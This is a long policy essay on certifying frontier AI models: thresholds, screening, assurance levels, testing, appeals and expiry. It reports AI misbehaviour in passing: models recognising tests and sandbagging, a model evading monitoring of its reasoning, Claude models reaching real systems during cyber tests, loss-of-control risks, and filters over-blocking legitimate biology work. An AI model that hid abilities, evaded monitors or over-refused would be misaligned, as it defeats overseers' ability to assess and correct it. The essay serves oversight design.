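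General benchmarks are cheap to run, and developers run them anyway. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines four of them into one score. It applies a statistical method, principal component analysis, to the results of more than 30 models to find the weights that best capture what the four tests have in common. The weights are 2.60 for general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), 3.27 for hard science (GPQA-diamond), 2.30 for mathematics (MATH-level-5) and 1.98 for programming (HumanEval). To score a model, the regulator writes its four results as fractions, multiplies each by its weight, adds the products and subtracts 5.25.

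The regulator picks a reference model, and any model that scores at least as well is covered. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, the threshold was 0.99. A model with results of 70, 50, 60 and 90 percent, in the order above, would score 1.37 and be covered. The score measures general capability rather than danger.

Definitions of frontier AI measure a model's distance behind the best in different ways. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier AI if its general performance is no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Both definitions depend on the pace of progress. If progress stopped for a year, no new model could meet the Forum's definition, even one as dangerous as the leading models.

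A revenue threshold is easy to verify and spares small companies, but a developer's revenue is a poor guide to what its models can do. *The California Report* cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built highly influential models while still small, and warns that revenue thresholds can also catch huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. American bills often pair a compute threshold with one for revenue or cost, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Requiring developers to exceed both creates the gap already seen in the FRONTIER Act, under which a laboratory with almost no sales would owe no audit. If exceeding either is enough, the rule misses fewer dangerous models but covers more harmless ones.

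### Why training compute has weakened

For years, developers made models more capable mainly through pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text by training on vast amounts of it. More compute reliably improved its predictions. Erben and colleagues still considered compute the best indicator available before release, but four developments have weakened its link with capability.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model further by rewarding good answers, can greatly improve particular skills with modest amounts of compute. DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model after pre-training, to strengthen the model's reasoning. Total training compute doesn't show how a developer divided it between stages, so two models with the same total may differ widely in what they can do.

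A model can also use more compute each time someone gives it a task, by reasoning for longer or trying many answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this might let a model below the threshold match those above it. The gains were limited, at least at that time, because many techniques hit a plateau, and an early model like GPT-4 could probably not have made good use of 100,000 times its usual compute. But *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that the extra training that teaches a model to use more compute well can itself take very little compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none imposes duties based on compute at the time of use. Adding this compute to the total would be awkward anyway, because a developer does not know in advance how much its users will use.

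Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If, hypothetically, the computation needed halved every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, well below a threshold of 10^26.

Distillation trains a small model on a large one's outputs. The small model gains much of the large one's ability without repeating the large one's training run. A law could add the large model's training compute to the small one's total, but then a tiny chatbot trained on a few thousand answers from a frontier model would count as a frontier model.

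All four developments mainly cause false negatives. A very high compute figure is still good evidence that a model is near the frontier, since few companies would pay for such a run to get a mediocre model, but a low figure is much weaker evidence that a model is harmless. *The California Report* and *Beyond Training* both conclude that compute works best as a first filter. But dangerous models that this filter misses never reach the later tests, so either the compute threshold must be low or there must be other criteria for selecting models to test.

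### Notice first, then a short screen

A two-stage rule can do both. In the first stage, a cheap trigger obliges the developer to notify the regulator. In the second, a short screen decides whether the model needs full certification. A developer would have to give notice if any one of these conditions held (the figures are illustrative):

- The model's total training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.
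- The developer built it from the outputs or parameters of a model that needed certification, and it scores close to the regulator's reference model on one cheap general test.
- The developer trained it mainly on biological or chemical data, using more than 10^23 operations.

The first figure is already in the EU's AI Act. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept the duties on the largest models, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

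Developers should notify the regulator early enough for it to prepare. Erben and colleagues describe how a developer's knowledge grows from rough plans, up to a year before training, to an exact figure at the end. They recommend a first notice when the developer commits its computers to the run, typically three or four weeks before training starts, then more detail when training ends and again when the model is final. Some developers may come to update their models continuously, with no clear start to training. Their duty to notify could begin when they commit to a training programme that they expect to cross the threshold within a set period.

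The screen should be short and run in steps, so that it rules out weak models early. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' version, a model that scores below 65 percent on a general knowledge test needs no further testing. The rest take harder science and mathematics tests, and only the models that do well on those take the expensive tests of programming and independent work. No test should cost more than about $1,000 to run or take one skilled person more than three days. Many of the tests Hobbhahn and colleagues chose are now too easy for the best models, but the procedure works equally well with harder ones.

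General tests only show how close a model is to the frontier, so the screen also needs a few days of tests for specific hazardous abilities, such as finding flaws in software or planning work with pathogens. The tester should give the model as much compute as a well-funded user could buy, which partly addresses the problem of compute at the time of use. A model should go on to full certification if it does well on either set of tests. A study edited by Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) similarly recommends reserving costly safety evaluations for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses.

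The screen should send a model on to certification when the expected loss prevented exceeds the cost of certifying it. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous enough to cause a disaster, L the expected loss if it is, C the cost of certifying it, and q the chance that certification would prevent the loss. Certification is worth its cost when p × q × L > C, or p > C ÷ (q × L). If certification costs $5 million, the expected loss is $5 billion and certification works half the time, the cut-off is 0.2 percent. These numbers are invented, but with any plausible ones the screen would send many harmless models on to certification. If q is very low, the case for such a broad screen weakens, and the money would do more good spent on better tests.

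### Four invented models

The first is a flagship model that a large company plans to train with 5 × 10^26 operations. The company notifies the regulator a few weeks before training. Nobody doubts that the model will exceed the screen's cut-off, so the company can skip the screen and apply for certification. Almost any trigger would have covered this model, and a rule that only had to cover flagships could be much simpler.

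The same company then distils the flagship into a model nearly as capable, using only 4 × 10^24 operations. This is below a compute threshold of either 10^25 or 10^26. The model still meets the second condition for notice, because the company built it from the flagship's outputs and it scores close to the reference model. It does well on the screen, so it needs certification. If a rival had secretly collected the outputs and distilled the model, the regulator would have to rely on its test scores, which would be much higher than expected for the declared compute.

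A university laboratory trains the third model on protein and DNA sequences, using 10^24 operations. The model cannot hold a conversation and would fail every general test, but it might help someone redesign a virus. The FRONTIER Act would not cover it at any level of compute, because the bill's definition of a foundation model requires broad training data and general output. Brundage and colleagues suggest several thresholds, some for particular risks, any one of which would be enough to cover a model. Under the two-stage rule, the laboratory gives notice and the model takes only the biological hazard tests. Most models like this are useful for medicine and pose little danger, so the regulator should also have staff who can grant exemptions within days. Otherwise the rule would mainly burden researchers.

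The last model is a fine-tuned copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The original took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and has a certificate. A small company uses 10^22 more to adapt it to hospital records. The FRONTIER Act counts the compute for the original run and later fine-tuning together, so on a literal reading the copy is a frontier model, although the company contributed about 1/20,000 of its compute. It is unclear whether the company is therefore a frontier developer.

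Counting all the compute would cover thousands of harmless copies, while counting only the company's own share would let someone strip out a model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars without notifying anyone. Neither total is much use for judging what the modification did. Erben and colleagues do not settle when a modified model becomes a new one, but a companion study in the same European collection proposes a better basis, which is changes in behaviour. A modifier would have to give notice if it removed safeguards, trained the model on a hazardous subject such as virology, or added a large share of new compute, so the hospital copy would need no notice.

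Much of this work should happen earlier, when the original developer asks to release the parameters. Once they are public, someone will fine-tune them, and safeguards that fine-tuning can remove offer little protection. The certifier should therefore fine-tune the model itself and test the resulting versions. The original certificate can then cover ordinary copies. The FRONTIER Act partly supports this approach by listing the release of a model's parameters as an example of a substantial modification. No definition will stop people who modify a model and ignore the rule, so dealing with them is a matter for enforcement.

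### Fixed or moving thresholds

A threshold can be fixed at one level of compute or capability, or it can move with the best models, for example by being set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. The choice depends on what makes a model dangerous. A fixed threshold makes sense if the danger depends on what a model can do, whatever other models exist. Regulators might prefer a moving one if they think that people have adapted to older models and that the newest are the main danger because nobody has experience with them.

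The moving threshold is easier to administer. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that the number of models above any fixed compute figure would grow ever faster, while the number within a set distance of the largest model would stay roughly stable. Erben and colleagues wanted thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommended raising the EU's figure to 10^26, partly because the lower figure would catch older models that probably posed no systemic risk. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' scheme, the reference rises every six months, so models can also drop out.

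A model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after a better model appears. Suppose the threshold for certification is a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, and that the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, about the rate that Erben and colleagues report for 2018 to 2024. After two years the threshold will be about 20 times as high. If the compute needed for a given capability has also halved each year, a model as capable as one at today's threshold will need about an eightieth of the compute that triggers the rule. Many more developers will be able to afford to train such a model, and they will not need a certificate for it.

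Defenders of moving thresholds reasonably reply that society adapts, for instance by using new models to find and repair the software flaws that older ones could exploit. They add that certifying a model prevents little extra misuse if an equally capable one is already free to download. This second point holds only if the earlier model is available without safeguards. If all the earlier models have working safeguards, the first unprotected copy adds a great deal of danger, even if it is two years behind the frontier.

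It would probably be best to require certification both for models that reach a fixed level on the hazard tests and for models close enough to the frontier that their dangers are poorly understood. The regulator could relax the fixed level for a hazard when it had evidence that the danger had fallen, such as a new vaccine or widespread repairs to vulnerable software. A shortage of testers may also force the regulator to cover fewer models, but this does not make the models left out any safer. The regulator should therefore say openly whether it is covering fewer models because the danger has fallen or because there are too few testers.

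Moving thresholds also give developers less certainty, since a rival's announcement can change who is covered. A company might exaggerate the size of its largest training run to raise the threshold above its other models.

### Avoidance and its signs

The simplest way to avoid a compute threshold is to stop just short of it. A developer that trains with 9.5 × 10^25 operations instead of 10^26 avoids certification and loses very little capability. A cluster of models just under the threshold would suggest that developers are doing this. Setting the notice threshold well below the level at which regulators expect danger makes avoidance less attractive, because developers would have to give up much more capability to escape notice. The regulator should also be able to apply its rules to individual models below the threshold. EU officials can designate a model below their compute threshold using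 evidence such as its benchmark results or number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert them to candidates.

A developer could also split a training run between companies. For example, one company could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a sister company could add 3 × 10^25. The law can prevent this by counting all the compute that went into the model, whoever paid for it. Splitting a run between data centres is harder to detect, because no single cloud provider sees the whole run. Reinforcement learning makes runs easier to split this way, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes, because the machines need to exchange updates less often.

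The EU's threshold counts floating-point operations, a particular kind of arithmetic, so its wording could miss training that uses integer operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title as Erben and colleagues' study, advised the EU to say "operations" instead. The FRONTIER Act counts both integer and floating-point operations.

A developer could also report a false number. The laws depend on what developers report, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no independent technical system for checking those reports in the jurisdictions it studied. Erben and colleagues would require developers to calculate compute by two methods and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. Regulators could also compare the figures with electricity use and cloud providers' records, protect employees who report cheating, and investigate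 models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. These checks would expose large lies better than small ones, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A developer that used 1.5 × 10^26 operations and reported 9 × 10^25 might well go undetected.

Some developers may decide that the rule does not apply to them. *The California Report* cites experience with an earlier AI rule in New York to warn that letting companies decide this for themselves can lead to widespread non-compliance. A developer near the threshold should have to file its calculation even if it concludes that it is exempt.

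The screen gives developers a different incentive, to make the model look weak. A developer might train it to do badly on the tests, or test it with poor instructions and tools. The model might also underperform on its own, if it has learned to recognise tests and has some reason to fail them. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage developers, because customers see a low score as a sign of a bad product. That is reasonable for general tests, but it does not apply to tests of skill with pathogens, where a low score does a developer no harm and may even help its sales.

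For the hazard tests, an outside tester should run the screen and keep some questions secret. Hobbhahn and colleagues would also ban training on the test questions and use the regulator's result whenever the regulator gets better performance from the model than the developer did. A model that solves hard chemistry problems but fails easy ones deserves a closer look. So does one whose score jumps after a little extra training on similar tasks, because so little training is unlikely to have taught it the skill from scratch. Neither sign proves cheating, but either is reason enough to send a model to full certification.

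### Who may revise the threshold

Any threshold set in a statute will become outdated, so someone must be able to change it without waiting for the legislature. The FRONTIER Act allows the Under Secretary to raise its thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years, and a change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

This limit is hard to reconcile with the bill's own criteria. Under them, the official must choose the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute figure. If the official found in 2028 that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could help to build biological weapons, only Congress could bring them under the Act. It is unclear whether the official could even reverse a mistaken increase,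 since doing so would lower the threshold.

Letting the agency raise the threshold but not lower it would assure small companies that it cannot extend its reach to them without a vote in Congress, and would leave the scope of a costly duty to elected legislators. But Congress could give that assurance more safely by setting a floor, say 10^25, and letting the agency move the threshold in either direction above it. Lowering the threshold could require published evidence and a longer notice period than raising it. If a model needed certification sooner, the agency could use a power to designate it individually.

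Erben and colleagues suggest that an expert body review the threshold twice a year and give guidance on how it is likely to change. Training runs usually take two to six months, and a developer halfway through one needs to know which rules will apply when it finishes. *The California Report* would go further and let regulators replace the metric itself. The FRONTIER Act's official could change only the numbers. If training compute stopped being a useful guide to danger, the official could not replace it, and raising the figure would make the problem worse.

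## Testing a model and issuing the certificate

Before a certifier tests a model, the legislature has to decide what counts as safe enough. It has four main options, and a model with the same test results can pass under one and fail under another.

### What a pass would mean

In an example where all the figures are invented, a certifier tests a large company's flagship model, trained with 5 × 10^26 operations. It finds that without safeguards, the model would give a novice real help in making a pathogen. With safeguards, the model still answers one harmful request in 2,000. The certifier also finds that about 200 people a year make a determined attempt to get this help, that each sends 100 requests, and that one answer is enough. If the requests are independent, each person succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^100, or about 5 percent, so about ten people a year succeed. If each of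 those ten has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the overall chance of a disaster is about 0.1 percent a year.

The legislature could have certifiers check only whether a developer follows its own safety policy. If the policy requires strong safeguards for a model and the developer has installed them, the model passes. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, the annual audits that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 would work this way. But a developer can rewrite its policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Both changes may be improvements, but a certifier checking only against Anthropic's policy would have had to accept them even if they were not.

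The legislature could instead fix a list of tests. If the list requires safeguards to stop 99.9 percent of harmful requests, the flagship, which stops 99.95 percent, passes. A pass then means that the model did well enough on tests chosen in advance. Developers like such lists because they can predict the result, and outsiders can use them to compare models. But tests become outdated quickly. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too near the top for the tests to measure further progress. Results also depend on apparently minor choices. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic has warned that a model's score can change with the order of the answer options or with a switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

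Under a risk limit, the legislature sets the highest acceptable probability of a disaster, say one in 10,000 a year, and the certifier judges whether the model is below it. The flagship fails because its estimated risk is about one in 1,000. Of the four standards, this one is closest to what the public wants to know, but it depends on an uncertain estimate. The flagship's figure assumes that each successful attacker has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. If that chance were one in a million, the flagship would pass easily, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

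The last option is to weigh benefits against risks, as the FRONTIER Act would. If a disaster would cost $5 trillion, the flagship passes as long as it brings more than $5 billion in benefits a year. Drug regulators make a similar comparison, but a patient who takes a drug gets the benefit along with most of the risk, whereas most victims of a pandemic would have had nothing to do with the model. The standard also requires the certifier to forecast a product's economic value, and people who test for biological weapons have no special skill at this.

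A risk limit is probably the best basis for deciding whether to certify a model, with a short list of compulsory tests as the minimum evidence. The legislature should set the limit, because how much danger to accept is a political question. The certifier should give its estimate of the risk as a range and explain the basis for it. It can also check whether the developer keeps its own promises, but that alone should not be enough to pass.

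The developer would start by submitting a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is below the limit. Anthropic's August report has roughly this form. In it, the company bases its conclusion about misalignment (models pursuing aims that their developer did not intend) on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. A certifier can challenge each claim in turn and report which one it trusts least, which is more useful than a single number.

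### How deeply to look

Two certifiers can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. At the lowest level, the auditor mostly has black-box access, and so can send requests to the model and read its output. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access covers everything, including the parameters.

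| Level | Time | Main access | What an auditor can detect | What an auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
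| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; records of compute, decisions and incidents; interviews across the company | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any process, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties |
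| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all systems; surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. At AAL-2, it relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, for example by repeating some of the company's tests and checking that the model it examined is the one customers get. The auditor still assumes that the company is not trying to deceive it.

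In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. To rule out a large hidden training run, an auditor has to account for nearly all of a company's computing, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do that. Some of the tools would have to supply cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model. For AAL-4, the chips themselves would have to produce proof of what they had run, and inspectors would take some apart to look for tampering. The organisational obstacles are that AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors on long engagements, paid by somebody other than the company, and that few companies would now let outsiders read their internal messages about safety as they are written. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 could be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if heavy investment began soon.

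AAL-2 was expected to become practical by the middle of 2026, and some recent work comes close to it. For its autumn study of how fast AI research was speeding up at Anthropic, METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR did not assess whether a particular model was fit for release, but a certifier would need similar access to do that.

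A law that took effect in 2027 could therefore require AAL-2 for flagship models and AAL-1 for lesser ones. Certification at these levels would catch many honest mistakes, but a developer determined to lie might still get a certificate. Company officers should have to sign the statements that the certifier takes on trust, so that they face personal penalties for false ones.

### From notice to draft findings

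The cost of a delay depends mostly on when it happens. A week lost while the flagship model is still training costs the company almost nothing. But if a finished model would earn $300 million a month after costs, the company loses about $70 million and part of its lead over rivals for each week it waits. Anthropic, for example, had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held them back from general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks, according to a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months by waiting, but he also says the wait let many companies secure their systems first.

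As much of the work as possible should therefore be done before training ends. The company gives its first notice a few weeks before training starts. By about the middle of training, it should have a certifier and have sent it the planned safeguards, an expected finishing date and a first version of the safety case. If a company applies only when its model is ready, the testers will be busy with another company's model.

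Next, the certifier and the developer agree on the scope. The certifier writes threat models, which describe who might use the model to cause harm and by what steps, and lists the versions it will examine. The list matters because most developers have several versions, which may include a cheaper variant, a special edition for a government customer and an internal copy with wider permissions, and the best-behaved version is usually the easiest to inspect. The certifier then records its tests and pass marks with the regulator before it sees any results, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. A dispute about scope does little harm during training, but it is as harmful as any other delay if it continues after the run ends, so the regulator should settle disputes within a week or two.

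The company then gives the testers access to the model, including a version without safeguards, because the safeguards might fail after release. The testing environment has to keep the company's secrets from leaking and prevent the company from seeing the test questions. Brundage and colleagues mention one such system that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried, though at that time only on small models that were not in normal service.

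The test environment also has to contain the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests built by an evaluation partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's first search, covering roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases, which the company found later while assembling transcripts to share with METR. A certifier should have another team attack its test environment before putting an unprotected model inside, even if this takes several days.

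This step produces a log of what the certifier asked for and what it received. If the company refuses something without good reason, the certifier should assume the worst about what was withheld, as financial auditors may do. Any legal deadline for the certifier should run from the day access is complete. Otherwise a company could shorten the tests by handing over the model late.

The certifier's staff then test the model's capabilities. They give the unprotected model good tools and instructions and try to bring out the most dangerous things it can do. They can begin on early versions during training, but have to repeat the important tests on the finished model, when time is short. The evidence consists of transcripts and scores with margins of error. The tests include open-ended tasks as well as fixed benchmarks. In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) describes eight open-ended challenges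 for AI agents, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also drew on preliminary results from several unreleased tests.

Another group attacks the safeguards. It should try long conversations as well as single questions, because a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. It should also check that the safeguards are running. Anthropic's August report disclosed a gap in one of its chemical and biological filters that the company had not noticed for 11 months. Checking logs of live traffic might have revealed this gap, which a laboratory test could have missed. The group should also count false alarms, or certification will push developers to block too much. Amodei concedes that Anthropic's biological filters already stop enough legitimate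 work for biologists to joke about them. Repairing and retesting a failed safeguard could take weeks, so the certifier should start by testing the filters on the company's previous model, which the new one will probably share.

The certifier also reviews the company's security and its internal use of the model, since someone who steals the parameters can run the model without any of its safeguards. A procedure built around release fits internal use poorly, because employees and AI agents inside the company may have been using the model for months by then. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. An assessment like this covers a whole company over a period, so a certifier could carry one out once or twice a year and rely on the latest when a model comes up for release. The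 law should also require a short interim approval before a company gives a new model wide internal permissions.

Outside evaluators may be given more documents than they can read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that the six METR employees now inside Anthropic will spend most of their capacity just keeping up with the documents. A certifier should therefore list what it did not have time to read.

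Finally, the company receives the draft findings and has, say, ten days to correct factual errors. It may also dispute the conclusions, but the certifier only has to record and answer the objection. METR (2026) is a good model for this stage. After Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in March, METR published its reviews of both the original and the revised version, with an account of the differences. Readers can then see what the developer changed after criticism and whether the reviewers changed their minds. Waiting ten days at this point is expensive for the company, but it can take less time if it has no corrections.

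### How much the evidence can bear

Many of the certifier's tests will have found nothing. Suppose that its staff made 3,000 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them failed. The 95 percent upper bound on the true success rate p is then about 0.1 percent, which is the solution to (1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05 and roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. At that rate, a million attempts by real attackers would succeed about 1,000 times. The rate could be higher if real attackers are more skilled than the testers or use different methods. After release, they will also have more time and will read about each other's successes.

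Models can also recognise tests. Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that its models may do so more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model that knows it is being tested might behave well only during the test, or it might "sandbag", deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. The problem seems to be growing. According to OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. Certifiers can make tests more realistic, study transcripts from ordinary use, or examine the model's internal workings for signs that it is holding back, but none of these methods is dependable yet.

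The field has no agreed test for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight. Khan notes that it also has no agreed way to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that OpenAI's blueprint leaves both methods for a government agency to work out later. Until it does, a certifier can more easily test the controls around a model than what the model would try to do. The certifier can plant an act of sabotage in the company's systems and see whether the monitors catch it, without knowing whether the model would ever attempt one. This works less well as models get better at evading monitors, so the certifier should label any finding on loss of control "provisional".

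METR's review of Anthropic's August report is an example of expert judgement under these conditions. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026, up from "very low" in its previous rating. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

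Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on the safeguards and on the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

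It is unclear whether those models should have received a certificate, because the reviewers agreed with the developer's conclusion but found its argument inadequate. The same thing had happened in May, when METR (2026) agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. Among other faults, the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

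The developer should bear the burden of proof in certification. If its safety case is inadequate, the certifier should refuse the certificate unless the certifier's own evidence fills the gap, as METR's did in May. In October the reviewers had only the company's report. A certifier in that position should ask for more access and run its own tests before deciding.

More access will not always settle the question. By November METR had seen extensive internal data for a separate review of the risks from automated research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A certifier with that finding might reasonably pass the models but require the precautions that the threshold was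 meant to trigger.

Even a narrow, dated certificate carries information. Suppose the certifier initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that its tests would find the ability 70 percent of the time if it were present and never raise a false alarm. If the tests find nothing, the probability falls to (0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9), or about 3 percent. If the model recognises half the tests and hides the ability in those, the probability falls only to about 7 percent. That result is much weaker, but still more useful to a regulator than the original 10 percent estimate.

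A useful certificate might record that in March 2027 a team of 12 attacked version 4.1 for three weeks, with its biological filter running and without access to its parameters. It would state that the team obtained no complete recipe for any pathogen on a named list. It would also state that nobody tested the model with long-term memory and that the finding on loss of control was provisional. An insurer or a hospital could use this information. The law should forbid developers from advertising a model as "certified safe", since no certifier will have found it safe.

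### Passing, refusing and appealing

People at the certifier who did not run the tests should decide whether a model passes, because testers who have spent weeks with a company's staff may find it hard to fail its model. The model passes if the whole estimated range of risk is below the legal limit, and fails if the whole range is above it. In many cases the range will include the limit, and the certifier can then grant a conditional pass, provided that the conditions bring the whole range below the limit.

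A conditional pass could help the hypothetical flagship model, whose risk was ten times the limit. If the company releases the model only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, the number of determined attackers with access might fall from 200 to ten. The chance of a disaster would then be about one in 20,000 a year, half the limit. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar when it offered its Mythos-class models to a limited set of partners before general release.

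Conditions on a certificate should restrict what the company may do now, and the certifier should be able to check them. The certifier can also add a requirement such as "improve the biological filter by June" if the model is safe enough to release without the improvement. It shouldn't accept that promise in place of a working filter, because the company would then be releasing a dangerous model. If the company breaks a condition, the certificate should lapse automatically.

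A certifier that refuses a certificate should give its reasons in writing, including which part of the safety case failed and what evidence would repair it. Suppose the company responds by closing any account after five blocked requests. If that limits each attacker to about five requests instead of 100, the chance of a disaster again falls to about one in 20,000. The certifier then only has to find out how easily a banned user can open another account, and rerun a sample of the earlier tests in case the change has broken something.

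The company should not be able to resubmit an unchanged model in the hope of a better result. If the tests wrongly pass a dangerous model 10 percent of the time, five independent attempts give it a 41 percent chance of passing at least once. A retest should require a relevant change or new evidence, and any new certifier should receive the record of earlier refusals.

Appeals could go to a small standing panel of technical experts, with 30 days to decide. The panel would consider whether the certifier followed its procedure, got important facts wrong or reached a conclusion that its evidence could not support. Any new test results would go back to the certifier. The model would stay unreleased during the appeal. This is hard on a developer whose appeal succeeds, but releasing the model first would make it pointless to uphold the refusal. The regulator should also be able to appeal against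 a pass, perhaps after a complaint from one of the testers, so that the panel can correct mistaken passes as well as mistaken refusals.

The law also needs a rule for when the certifier misses its deadline. OpenAI's blueprint, like the American AI Security Act, would let the developer release the model if the government evaluator ran late, so a shortage of staff would weaken the requirement. Khan points out that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release even if it finished on time, whereas Anthropic's proposal of the same month would let the government block or reverse one. But making developers wait indefinitely would be unfair to them and would let an incompetent certifier stop a product. A compromise is to pass an overdue case to the regulator, which would have two weeks to decide. If the regulator also missed its deadline, the developer could release the model to vetted customers only.

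### Publication, expiry and updates

The regulator and the company's board should get the full report, and the public should get the certificate with a summary of the evidence. Publishing these need not hold up the model's release by more than a day, so there is little excuse for publishing them late. Disputes will mostly be about redactions. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing details that could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, since a report that speeds up a rival's research could increase the danger it describes.

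METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Certifiers should have to do the same, and say whether a reader could reach their conclusion from the public evidence alone. When a company and its certifier disagree about a redaction, the regulator can decide, since it already has the unredacted report.

A certificate should expire after a year at most, even if the model never changes. People find new ways to use old models, attackers share their methods, and better testing may expose an ability that the certifier missed. Six months would be safer if the certifier passed the model mainly because it was too weak to do much harm, which was METR's judgment of Anthropic's models in October. A company that fails to renew in time would have to restrict the model to vetted customers or withdraw it.

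Most certificates will need review sooner, because developers change their models constantly. Brundage and colleagues would tie a certificate to stated conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. A material change would suspend or downgrade the certificate until someone reviewed it. They admit that nobody agrees yet on what makes a change material. One approach is to define in advance which changes a certificate covers. Anthropic tried this in a 2025 report, reviewed by METR (2025), on the risk of sabotage by its models. The company argued that its assessment would also hold for future models within a stated scope.

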